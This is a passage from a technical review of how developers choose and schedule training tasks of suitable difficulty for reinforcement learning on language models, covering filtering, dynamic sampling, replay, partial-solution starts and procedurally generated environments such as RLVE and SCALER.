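If transfer is that strong, training on easier tasks might help a model learn tasks it currently never solves. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a path-finding puzzle. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped network and has to give the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. On networks with ten branches of ten nodes each, a model with 1.5 billion weights never succeeded. Its success rate stayed at zero after training with each of four RL methods, three of which were designed for rare rewards.

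Prakash and Buvanesh then made half of the training set easier by using networks with five branches of five nodes each. The model learned to solve the ten-by-ten networks with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the five-by-five networks scored about 65% on the ten-by-ten ones, and a model trained on both scored about 85%.

Even easier networks didn't help. With two long branches, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, a strategy that fails when there are ten. With five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half.

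A developer may not need to predict which easier version of a real task will work, which would be hard to do. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of network in equal parts, the model solved the hardest ones too. However, they tested only one small model on one artificial puzzle, and most real work doesn't come in neat sizes as puzzles do.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that practice tasks of similar difficulty can differ greatly in how much they help a model learn. It used puzzles from Manufactoria, a game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to detect a particular pattern of colours, and a model with 4 billion weights failed in all 128 attempts. The model nearly mastered this family after practising on a related one about matching patterns, but made no progress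 after practising on an equally difficult one that treats the colours as binary numbers.

They also got the model to solve the pattern puzzles without training it on easier ones. Training with only a pass/fail reward failed, however long it ran, so they first gave partial credit for each test case that a solution passed. Once this had raised the rate of full solutions slightly above zero, they switched back to pass/fail. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*.

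The flat stretch still provided some training signal. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so even a pass rate of 0.1% would give at least one group with both passes and failures in about half of the steps. Partial credit helped by raising the pass rate above exactly zero, where the model would have nothing to learn from however long it trained. However, the flat stretch took about 346,000 rollouts. The method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial scores rose a little but the model never produced a full solution.

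Training on easy tasks also helps less as the test tasks get harder. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using only problems at the most basic level of difficulty. It then solved 50% to 75% of the problems one level up, 15% to 50% at the next level, and fewer than 10% at the level after that. It solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

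### Problems that stay unsolved after correct answers appear

A model can succeed at a task a few times and still not learn it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The paper called a problem "unlearnable" if the model found at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, it counted only problems that met this definition in three separate runs.

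| Model | Unlearnable | Learned | No correct answer in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17% | 14% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems, and the rest varied from run to run. Roughly half of the problems with correct answers and consistent results never improved much.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable problems had too few successes. They sampled more rollouts and reused old successes so that every group had exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones, but the gap between the learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained with groups of 64, with training on correct solutions from another model, and with looser limits on how far each update could move the policy.

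They then compared the weight updates that different problems produced. Correct answers to easy problems pushed the weights in similar directions, so practice on one helped with the others. Correct answers to unlearnable problems pushed the weights in directions that few other problems shared. Another language model also scored the reasoning behind those answers as poor, and a model can learn little from correct answers reached that way. In one case, the model being trained described a three-dimensional region as a square, miscalculated its area, multiplied by an arbitrary eighth, and arrived at the right volume.

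Training on easier tasks doesn't always help a model solve harder ones. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the unlearnable ones into smaller steps. The model they trained learned the steps well but still couldn't combine them. Training it on 20 billion more tokens before RL made the updates for hard problems more similar to those for other problems. That is promising, but they didn't show that this extra training made the unlearnable problems learnable.

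"Unlearnable" is probably too strong a word. Under the 10% cutoff, a problem whose success rate rises from 1% to 9% counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues also mention that the success rate on some of these problems eventually jumped in longer runs, while accuracy on other problems dropped. The drop fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that long training on hard problems leads to forgetting. A developer might be able to get a model to learn such a problem by training longer, but the model would get worse at other problems.

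Larger models also fail to improve on some problems. Zhu, Cai and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight model on four programming problems for 60 steps. The pass rates on two of them rose from about 16% and 22% to around 80%. A third rose from 12% to 37%, and the fourth stayed at 12.5%. At that pass rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, which gives the model plenty of signal to learn from, yet it learned nothing from the fourth problem. A pass rate measured before training isn't enough to tell such a problem from one the model will master quickly.

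### Choosing a starting mix for a long run

The best task for the next update is usually one the model already solves fairly often. In a long training run, that task soon saturates, and tasks that were too hard at the start take its place. The table shows a simple case in which training uses groups of eight and raises the log-odds of solving each task by 3.

| Pass rate at start | Mixed groups at start | Pass rate at end | Mixed groups at end |
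|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 32% |
| 80% | 83% | 99% | 9% |

A developer who picks only tasks with pass rates near 50% gets a fast start but runs short of signal later. Picking only tasks near 5% wastes about two-thirds of the early groups but leaves the developer with excellent tasks by the end. This comparison assumes an equal shift for both sets of tasks, but harder tasks tend to gain less, so the real gap would be somewhat different.

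This favours starting with a spread of difficulties, weighted towards tasks the model solves occasionally. Medium tasks drive early learning and may help the model start solving harder ones. Hard tasks become useful later, as long as their answer keys are correct. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest keeping some easy tasks in the mix, or at least testing on them regularly, to catch forgetting.

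Zhu, Cai and colleagues' full recipe follows this pattern. They first trained on about 9,000 problems of varied difficulty, with 8 rollouts each, and then on a shrinking set of the hardest problems from another collection, with at least 64 rollouts each. The model reached 65.3% on LeetCode and 18.2% on Codeforces. Training only on the hard problems gave 55.0% and 14.2%, and training only on the broad set gave 59.2% and 10.2%. The tests are small, and the two stages also differed in response length and number of rollouts, so the order of difficulty may not explain all of the improvement.

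A fixed mix is only a starting point, since a developer can also change which tasks the model sees as its pass rates move.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all used mathematics, programming or puzzles. The arithmetic of mixed groups is the same for a model of any size, but the difficulty labels don't carry over. A current frontier model would solve nearly all of the hardest tenth of GSM8K, so a developer has to measure pass rates again on the model being trained.

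Choosing tasks well may matter more for stronger models. In Pikus and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the hardest and easiest sets was 31 points for Qwen3-14B but only 4 for the weaker Llama model, which still had something to learn from the easy problems. A frontier model has mastered far more of the available problems, so a careless selection would include more that it learns nothing from.

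Scaling up models doesn't eliminate tasks with no successes either. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 tests, even GPT-5 solved none of the hardest Manufactoria puzzles. Newer models may well solve them, but developers will then want to train on harder tasks.

The evidence from larger models is limited. Zhu, Cai and colleagues repeated their recipe on a large internal model. After the broad stage, its LeetCode score fell from 62.7% to 61.1% and its Codeforces score from 15.5% to 12.3%. After the hard stage, the scores rose to 72.2% and 19.4%. This suggests that hard problems remain useful at a larger scale, but the team didn't try medium problems alone or a different order on that model. The transfer result from Decugis and colleagues comes from a model with 35 billion weights, and the training and test tasks both involved software bugs.

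The exact numbers in these studies are the findings least likely to carry over to a frontier run. The shares of problems that Chen and colleagues found unlearnable come from models with at most 3 billion weights, and they depend on the dataset and on what each model learned before RL. Forgetting could also be milder or harder to notice in a frontier run that mixes many kinds of work. A developer with a large budget would do better to repeat the comparison of easy, medium and hard problems in a short run of its own model than to copy a target pass rate from any of these studies.

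## Choosing tasks from a fixed pool as the model improves

Many developers start with a fixed pool of tasks, whose pass rates change as the model learns. They can make more rollouts useful by choosing which tasks the model attempts or where in a task it starts.

### Filtering the pool before training

The simplest approach is to filter the pool once, before RL begins. The model attempts every task several times, and the developer removes tasks with pass rates that are too high or too low. There is no standard cutoff. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes removing only the tasks that the starting model solved every time. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains models to analyse data, keeps tasks with pass rates from 10% to 80%. *S1-VL* (2026), a project on scientific questions with images, keeps only those below 40%.

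A stricter filter leaves fewer tasks. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains on open-ended questions and grades the answers with rubrics, compared several ranges of pass rates. Keeping tasks with pass rates of 20% to 50% left 8,000 tasks, while 10% to 30% left 3,500. The model trained on the harder set scored 1.3 and 4.4 points lower on two tests and about the same on a third. The lower scores could be due to having fewer tasks rather than harder ones.

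These pass rates come from the model before training, so NVIDIA also changed the mix of tasks during the run. Early batches contained mostly easy tasks, and the target pass rate then fell steadily. When progress stalled, the team remeasured the pass rate on every task with the best version of the model so far and built a new schedule. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar first measurement for environments with adjustable difficulty, with each one starting at a level where the model succeeds half the time.

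### Discarding groups after the rollouts

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filters tasks at every training step with a method called *dynamic sampling*. The training program runs a full group of rollouts on each task in a batch and discards groups in which the rollouts all succeed or all fail. It then draws more tasks until the batch is full.

If 25% of groups are mixed, the program has to attempt about four tasks for each one it uses. Yu and colleagues trained on 512 tasks per step with 16 rollouts each. With 25% of groups mixed, a full batch of that size would take about 33,000 rollouts, of which 8,192 would contribute to the update. As the policy masters more of the pool, fewer groups are mixed, and at 10% the program has to attempt about ten tasks for each one it uses.

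Yu and colleagues found that the extra rollouts didn't lengthen training much. A step can't finish until its longest responses do, so shorter ones may add little to the waiting time. The run also needed fewer steps. Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. They added it last, on top of four other changes, so part of the gain may depend on those.

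*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the computing time per step, and after accuracy peaked around step 75, the run without it did better. The cause of the worse result is unclear. The paper suggests that discarding correct answers leaves only worse ones to compare, but DAPO's rule drops only whole groups that carry no signal.

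Dynamic sampling also discards many hard tasks that the model could learn from. With groups of eight rollouts, it discards 85% of the groups from a task with a 2% pass rate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives such tasks more rollouts, which keeps them in training. The model still makes dozens of failed attempts for each success.

### Screening tasks with a few rollouts

A developer can save much of this compute by rejecting tasks before running a full group. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two mathematics models on 1,000 problems from the DAPO training set, with 50 attempts per problem. The model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and the model with 7 billion did so on 25.8%. Some of these problems were probably solvable but very hard, since a problem with a 1% pass rate produces 50 failures in a row about 60% of the time. Dynamic sampling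 would still usually run a full group on each one and then discard it.

SPEED-RL splits each group into two parts:

1. The policy attempts each task four to eight times.
2. The program drops the task if those attempts all succeed or all fail.
3. The policy makes the remaining attempts at the other tasks, for a total of 24 per task.
4. The program updates the weights using all 24 attempts.

To keep the hardware busy, the software runs the remaining attempts for one batch alongside the first attempts for the next.

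Suppose the model solves a quarter of the tasks in the pool half the time and never solves the rest. Dynamic sampling with groups of 24 would need about 96 rollouts for each group it used. Screening each task with eight rollouts first would need about 48.

Zhang and colleagues measured how long training took to reach a set accuracy on several mathematics tests. Training was 1.1 to 6.1 times as fast with SPEED-RL as with the same algorithm alone, and 3.3 times as fast on average. SPEED-RL was also about three times as fast as DAPO. These results may change, according to a note dated 5 September 2025, because the paper contains an issue under investigation. They don't measure how good the model eventually becomes.

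A short screening test rejects many hard but useful tasks. An eight-rollout screen keeps a task with a 5% pass rate 34% of the time, whereas a full group of 24 rollouts would contain both successes and failures 71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues still found that screening with four rollouts worked better than with six or eight, because the tasks it kept had pass rates closer to 50%. Screening with so few rollouts favours fast early progress over the hard tasks that may matter later in a long run.

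*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces screening rollouts with a small language model that reads each question and predicts whether a group of attempts would be all correct or all wrong. The small model trains alongside the policy so that its predictions keep up. But if it wrongly rejects a task, the policy makes no attempts that could reveal the mistake.

### Returning to recently useful tasks

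Ordinary training already measures the pass rate of every task it uses. Baroian and Berger use these measurements in Prompt Replay, which reuses tasks that were recently informative.

After each step, the program stores tasks with pass rates between 25% and 75%. Later batches of 32 tasks can include up to 24 stored ones, starting with those closest to 50%, and the rest come from the whole pool. A task has to wait 10 steps before it returns, and it can return at most 15 times. The program stores only the task, so whenever a task returns, the current policy writes new answers and the program recalculates the pass rate.

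The early gains from this method didn't last. When Baroian and Berger gave the ordinary run more time, it levelled off about two percentage points higher than the run using the method in two of three experiments. They suspect that their settings caused overfitting by reusing too few tasks too often.

Baroian and Berger had tested several waiting times on a small Qwen2.5 model to choose one, but all of them worked equally well. The model improved about as much when it trained on the same 32 problems at every step as when it used all 13,000. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, so Baroian and Berger discarded the comparison and used other models for their main results.

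The method saves time only when generating rollouts is the slowest part of training. In one experiment, the researchers had to double the number of processors generating rollouts. Those processors were then partly idle during weight updates, so needing fewer rollouts no longer made training faster.

### Starting partway through a solution

A developer can also make a task easier by having the model continue from a good partial attempt, or harder by having it continue from a bad one.

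In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu and colleagues take these starts from the model's own rollouts, which they group in eights. Every group with both successes and failures contributes to the update as usual. If only one or two rollouts succeed, the program also saves the opening of a successful one, and the model makes new attempts from that point. If six or seven succeed, the program saves the opening of a failed one instead.

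In the leap-day task, a helpful start might include finding the right function and reproducing the crash. A harmful start might include a bad edit that the model would have to notice and correct. The software recreates the start by rerunning the saved commands, and the update covers only what the model does afterwards.

A controller sets how much of the saved attempt to replay. It has separate settings for tasks with one, two, six and seven successes, and it tracks the average pass rate of the new attempts for each group. If the average for one-success tasks falls below 47%, the controller replays a further 5% of the successful attempt. If the average rises above 53%, it replays 5% less. For tasks that the model usually solves, it makes the opposite changes, because replaying more of a failed attempt makes the task harder.

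Zhu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A 14-billion-weight model matched the best score from ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133. Its own best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. A 32-billion-weight model took 173 hours instead of 268 to come within normal variation of the ordinary run's best score. Each score is an average over eight evaluations of one trained model, so these results don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

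A smaller experiment on mathematics problems compared ordinary training with partial and full versions of the method. Ordinary training took 211 steps to level off. Replaying half of each saved attempt, with no controller, cut this to 131 steps, and adding the controller cut it to 110. When the controller adjusted only the tasks that the model usually failed, training took 186 steps. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making easy tasks harder.

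The controller kept the average pass rate close to 50%, but pass rates on individual tasks still varied widely. In 27% of the groups with replayed starts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Only 9% of the groups with replayed starts had exactly four successes.

This method can't help with a task that the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to copy. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, gets around this by giving the model the opening of a written reference solution. The method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, works as follows:

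1. Before training, a small test estimates what share of the solution the model needs to succeed half the time.
2. Every 10 steps, the controller compares the recent pass rate with the 50% target. It draws a line through its last two measurements and moves towards the share at which the line reaches 50%, changing it by at most 5 percentage points.
3. Tasks that looked hard at the start get up to 15 percentage points more of the solution than this shared setting, and easy ones get up to 15 points less.
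4. Over the last fifth of training, the help shrinks to zero, so the model finishes by solving whole problems alone.

Beliaev trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested it, without help, on 1,000 similar ones.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.1% |
| GRPO without the never-solved problems | 30.8% |
| Fixed amounts of help for each problem | 36.2% |
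| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% |

All four methods used the same amount of computation for training. Removing the problems the model never solved barely helped, but making them solvable helped a lot. After training, the model could solve about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts.

Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave similar accuracies (46.5% to 48.2%, within the margin of error), while a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%. This fits the broad peak that the theory predicts.

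The comparison leaves out the roughly 37,000 rollouts used to measure difficulty beforehand, compared with about 123,000 during training. These extra rollouts take less compute because they involve no weight updates, so they probably account for little of the gain. Model size matters more. The improvement over GRPO was 22 points for a model with 0.6 billion weights but only 9 points for one with 4 billion, and Beliaev tested nothing larger.

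AdaPrefix-GRPO also needs a reference solution for every task. These are harder to supply for software. For example, a reference fix for the leap-day bug shows the finished edit but not the investigation that led to it. Beliaev adds that a model may learn less from succeeding half the time on the last few steps of a solution than from succeeding half the time on the whole problem.

### Errors in estimated pass rates

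Most of these methods use few rollouts per task. *VeriGraph* uses eight, so its range of 10% to 80% keeps tasks with one to six successes. With so few rollouts, the filter keeps about 19% of tasks with a true pass rate of 90%, which it should remove, and removes 43% of tasks with a true pass rate of 10%, which it should keep.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied how many rollouts it takes to reliably label a problem as difficult. They used 1,023 mathematics problems and a model with half a billion weights, and labeled a problem difficult if its pass rate was at most 10%. They then estimated how closely two separate measurements of the same model would agree, defining agreement as the number of problems labeled difficult in both measurements divided by the number labeled difficult in at least one.

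| Rollouts per problem | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

The required number of rollouts depends on how many problems lie near the cutoff, so it will differ for other models and datasets. In a test of the method, the agreement measured at 40 and 64 rollouts fell within the ranges predicted beforehand.

Tasks with no recorded successes are especially easy to misjudge. Chakma and colleagues found 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. In a later test with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A developer who deletes every task with no successes would therefore lose many that the model could eventually learn from. But keeping them all would leave some broken tasks in the pool. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on physics olympiad problems,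 treats a pass rate of zero as a sign that a problem is either hard or malformed.

Combining several noisy labels can work worse than pooling the rollouts behind them. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways to use 128 rollouts per problem. Counting all the successes together gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting the rollouts into four batches and requiring a problem to count as difficult in every batch gave 0.79. A developer should therefore add up the successes before applying a cutoff.

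This also weakens the evidence for "unlearnable" problems, which Chen and colleagues identified by requiring the same result in three training runs. Chakma and colleagues found 74 such problems when they required the same result in five runs, but 145 to 150 when they used a single run. They also found that performance on Chen and colleagues' original list improved at about a third of the rate for learnable problems. The listed problems are therefore better described as slow to learn than as unlearnable, although the replication used a shorter response limit and differed in some other settings.

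Noisy labels may do less harm to training than to claims about individual tasks. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two filters, which removed about 5% and 28% of the usable signal, and the final accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size, but it suggests developers can tolerate some mistakes in choosing tasks.

### Outdated estimates and forgotten skills

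Even a precisely measured pass rate goes out of date as the model improves. *P1-VL* therefore starts with problems that the model solves at most 70% of the time, then lowers that limit in stages as training continues.

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) updates the estimates throughout training, combining each new pass rate with a running average of earlier ones to smooth out noise. But the average lags behind an improving model. In Beliaev's experiment, each problem came up only about once every 100 steps, so an average over several visits would describe a much earlier policy. Beliaev's controller avoids this delay by combining thousands of recent rollouts across different tasks, but this provides less information about each task.

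Permanently filtering out mastered tasks also removes a protection against the forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues observed. If a mastered task stays in the pool, it provides a signal again as soon as the model fails at it, so training can correct the forgetting early. Dynamic sampling keeps this protection because it can draw the same task again later.

There are several ways to keep this protection without devoting much training to it. Prompt Replay fills at least a quarter of each batch from the whole pool. Luo and colleagues give easy tasks less weight in the update instead of removing them. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains models to act as agents, removes tasks with success rates above 80%. To keep the policy from drifting too far, however, it takes 10% to 20% of its RL tasks from the data used in an earlier stage of training. None of these papers isolates how much forgetting its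 approach prevents.

### Running out of useful tasks

All these methods choose from a fixed pool of tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tracked 1,948 problems through three rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table combines the paper's two hardest categories of problems that the model had solved at least once.

| Difficulty for the current model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 3 |
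|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 | 650 | 736 |
| Medium | 1,343 | 1,108 | 1,027 |
| Hard | 520 | 141 | 134 |
| Not solved in 256 attempts | 61 | 49 | 51 |

About three-quarters of the hard problems had moved into easier categories after one round. Later rounds changed little, and the number of unsolved problems barely fell. Many medium problems remained, but there were few hard ones left to replace them. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions used up the pool faster. Its count of easy problems rose from 141 to 1,070 in a single round.

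Better selection can use up the pool sooner, because the model spends more of its attempts on tasks it can learn from. Changing the starting point lets the model learn more from each task but doesn't add tasks. If a model reliably fixes 480 of the 500 bugs in a pool, even a perfect selection method has only 20 left to choose from. Some of those may be broken, and training repeatedly on the rest risks overfitting.

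## Environments with adjustable difficulty

A fixed pool eventually runs out of useful tasks, however well a developer chooses from it. A developer can avoid this by writing a program that generates new tasks at an adjustable difficulty. When the model masters one level, the program moves on to a harder one.

### Procedural generation

*Procedural generation* creates tasks automatically from rules. *DiscoGen* (2026) explains that a small number of variables define each task. RL researchers were already using procedural generation to train game-playing agents on a wide range of levels, so that the agents learned more than how to beat a few particular ones.

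For a language model, one program writes the problems and another checks the answers. To make a sorting task, the first program picks random numbers and puts them in a prompt. The second sorts the same numbers and compares the result with the model's answer. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 kinds of task that work this way, in areas such as algebra, graph theory and games.

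Even with an unlimited supply of problems, the task will saturate if the lists stay the same length, so the lists have to get longer as the model improves.

### The RLVE algorithm

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments that make this change automatically. Each environment has three parts:

- The *template* is the fixed wording of the prompt, with gaps to fill in.
- The *generator* is a program that takes a difficulty level (0, 1, 2 and so on) and produces random values for the gaps.
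- The *verifier* is the program that serves as the grader.

In the sorting environment, a list at level *d* has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is 3 at level 0, about 8 at level 10 and about 20 at level 20. The verifier gives −1 for an answer it can't parse and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)^10, where *x* of the *N* numbers are in the right place. An answer that swaps two numbers in a list of 20 earns 0.35. With partial credit, a group of attempts can provide a training signal even if none is completely right, as long as their rewards differ.

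For each environment, the training program keeps a window of difficulty levels:

1. The window starts with only level 0.
2. To make a problem, the program picks an environment at random and then a level at random from that environment's window.
3. The policy attempts the problem 16 times. If the problem came from the top level of the window, the program adds the results to a running count.
4. When the count reaches 128 attempts, or eight problems, the program calculates the accuracy. If it is at least 90%, the top of the window rises by one level.
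5. The window holds at most four levels. Once it is full, the bottom rises whenever the top does.
6. The count goes back to zero after every check, whether or not the model passed.

Suppose a model has reached level 20 in sorting. Its window covers levels 17 to 20, which use lists of about 15, 17, 18 and 20 numbers. The table shows invented results for the next four checks.

| Level checked | Correct attempts | Window after the check | List lengths |
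|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 of 128 (75%) | 17–20 | 15, 17, 18, 20 |
| 20 | 118 of 128 (92%) | 18–21 | 17, 18, 20, 22 |
| 21 | 109 of 128 (85%) | 18–21 | 17, 18, 20, 22 |
| 21 | 117 of 128 (91%) | 19–22 | 18, 20, 22, 24 |

The model now gets lists of 24 numbers for the first time and no longer gets lists of 17. The window never moves back down, so if the model later loses the ability to sort 20 numbers, it still gets lists of 18 to 24.

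The checks are noisy. A model needs 116 correct attempts out of 128 to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would pass about one check in five by luck, and it gets another chance every time it fails. Models will therefore often move up while their true accuracy is still slightly below 90%.

Difficulty can also rise slowly. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments at once, they sampled problems in batches of 384. If each step uses one such batch, an environment with a full window gets a check about every 21 steps. A model that passed every check would need roughly 400 steps to reach level 20. A strong model would waste much of that time on trivial problems, so it makes sense to start each environment at a level that suits the model, as the ZAYA1-8B team did.

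### Designing the levels

Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that a model that can solve the harder problems in an environment can also solve the easier ones, and it keeps using the earlier skill as it moves up a level. A model that can sort any list of 11 numbers can sort any list of 10, because adding a very small number to the front of the shorter list makes it a list of 11. A model that can integrate f + 1 can also integrate f.

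Difficulty levels aren't comparable between environments, so each environment needs its own window. In a sorting environment, one extra level makes the list about 10% longer. When the task is to find a route that visits every point of a network once, it adds one point. When the task is to find the minimum of a polynomial, it raises the highest power of *x* by two.

The other design rule is that checking an answer should be easier than finding it. To make a Sudoku puzzle, the generator starts with a completed grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid, and hides some cells. The verifier only has to check that the model's grid follows the rules, so it can accept any valid solution if there are several.

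The integration environment works backwards too. The generator makes up a function F, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and checks that the result matches that derivative. If the generator made up the function to be integrated instead, its integral might not be expressible in elementary functions.

In many other environments, the verifier's only advantage is that it can run code and the model can't. In one, taken from a Chinese programming olympiad, the model has to work out by reasoning how many orderings of a list meet certain conditions, while the verifier runs a known solution. Nobody needs a language model to sort lists or count orderings. Zeng and colleagues intend these environments as exercises, much as children learn to multiply by hand even though calculators exist.

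### Moving levels compared with fixed levels

Zeng and colleagues tested whether moving the difficulty window helps by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and, separately, on multiplication alone. They compared the moving window with fixed ranges of levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100.

With levels 0–1, the share of problems that gave any signal eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0–100, some problems stayed useful, but far fewer than with the moving window, and the model did worse both on the task it had trained on and on 50 environments it had never seen. The range 0–20 had an unfair advantage because the test of the trained task covered almost exactly those levels, but the moving window still did about as well or better.

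For sorting, the 0–100 range is a weak baseline. If the formula for list length holds up to level 100, a problem at that level requires an answer of about 41,000 sorted numbers, far more than the model could write within its limit of 8,192 tokens. The result for 0–20 is more useful because it shows that the moving window can match a well-chosen range without anyone choosing it.

Choosing a difficulty range gets harder as the number of environments grows. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the top level varied from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. A fixed range of 0–20 in every environment covers all of these levels, but it gave worse results for every model.

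This comparison probably overstates the moving window's advantage. More than a third of the fixed-range problems came from levels above 12, which no environment had reached, and the test on unseen environments used only levels 0–4. A fixed range of 0–5 would have been a stronger baseline, but it would still have been wrong for some environments, and a developer wouldn't know which ones without measuring.

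### One environment is not enough

Zeng and colleagues found that models benefit from training on a variety of environments, even though a single environment can generate any number of problems. They trained the same four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The first collection had only multiplication, and the second added division, sorting and a number game. Each larger collection improved accuracy on 50 unseen environments.

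The multiplication environment never ran out of problems, so the other environments must have helped by adding variety. However, the experiment used only one collection of each size, so the results could depend partly on which environments each collection included. The 50 unseen environments also came from the same set of 400, designed by the same team, so better scores on them are weaker evidence of general reasoning than better scores on outside tests.

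### Training past data saturation

Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving. Its earlier RL training had taken more than 20,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and covered about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and other areas.

After about 1,100 more GPU hours of training on the new environments, the model's average score on six outside tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. Another copy of the model continued training on the old data for 3,600 GPU hours and gained 0.49 points. The tests covered mathematics, programming and logic, and none of the environments imitated them.

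The model may have stopped improving because it made too few attempts at each problem, rather than because it had used up its old data. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got the same model to improve again on the kinds of task it had already trained on by having it make 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. The table shows their results, with GPU hours calculated from the running times on 64 processors.

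| Further training | GPU hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 8,600 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 11,100 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Even with 16 attempts, 41% of the samples came from mixed groups, so a lack of signal doesn't fully explain the plateau. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the small groups. An update based on a few attempts can make other correct answers less likely because they weren't in the sample. A sample of 512 attempts misses far fewer of them.

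More attempts and new environments both helped. The new environments used about a tenth of the compute, but the two teams used different tests, so their gains aren't directly comparable. The runs also had different length limits. Zeng and colleagues allowed responses of up to 24,576 tokens, while Liu and colleagues limited the prompt and response together to 16,384. The old training tasks also included Reasoning Gym puzzles, so procedural generation alone can't explain the 3.37 points.

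The old-data run at least seems to have had enough training. Liu and colleagues recorded a mathematics score of 62.08 after about 3,600 GPU hours and a slightly lower score after 8,600.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, starting from a model that had not yet been trained with RL for reasoning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, with identical settings. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. Part of that lead came from tests of programming and logic, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover. But that copy also did better on two of the mathematics tests and about as well on the others.

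### Letting difficulty fall and replacing environments

RLVE can't move its difficulty window down, and it keeps every environment for the whole run. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) changes both. A language model wrote the generators for its 2,739 environments, which are based on programming-contest problems, and it trains on 64 of them at a time.

Instead of a minimum accuracy for moving up, SCALER has a target accuracy. After each step, it updates an environment's difficulty as follows:

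new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target)

β sets how fast the difficulty changes, and the result has to stay between 0 and the environment's highest level. If β were 1 and the target 50%, an environment at difficulty 2.3 would move to 2.6 after an accuracy of 80%, and to 2.0 after an accuracy of 20%. A difficulty of 2.3 means that out of ten problems, seven come from level 2 and three from level 3. If the model forgets a skill, the problems get easier until it recovers.

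SCALER takes an environment out of use in any of three cases:

- its difficulty shows no upward trend over the last 10 steps;
- the model has failed every attempt for 5 steps in a row;
- the environment has been at its highest level for 5 steps in a row.

Another environment from the pool replaces it. The old one goes back into the pool, and the model may make more progress on it later.

SCALER's first rule would remove an environment where the model stays exactly at a 50% target, because the trend is flat, even though nearly all the environment's groups would be mixed. Removing it may still be sensible, because a problem in Zhu, Cai and colleagues' programming experiment gave plenty of signal for 60 steps without the model getting any better at it.

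Xu and colleagues compared their method with RLVE and with two fixed datasets. The table shows average scores on five tests for two model sizes.

| Training | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
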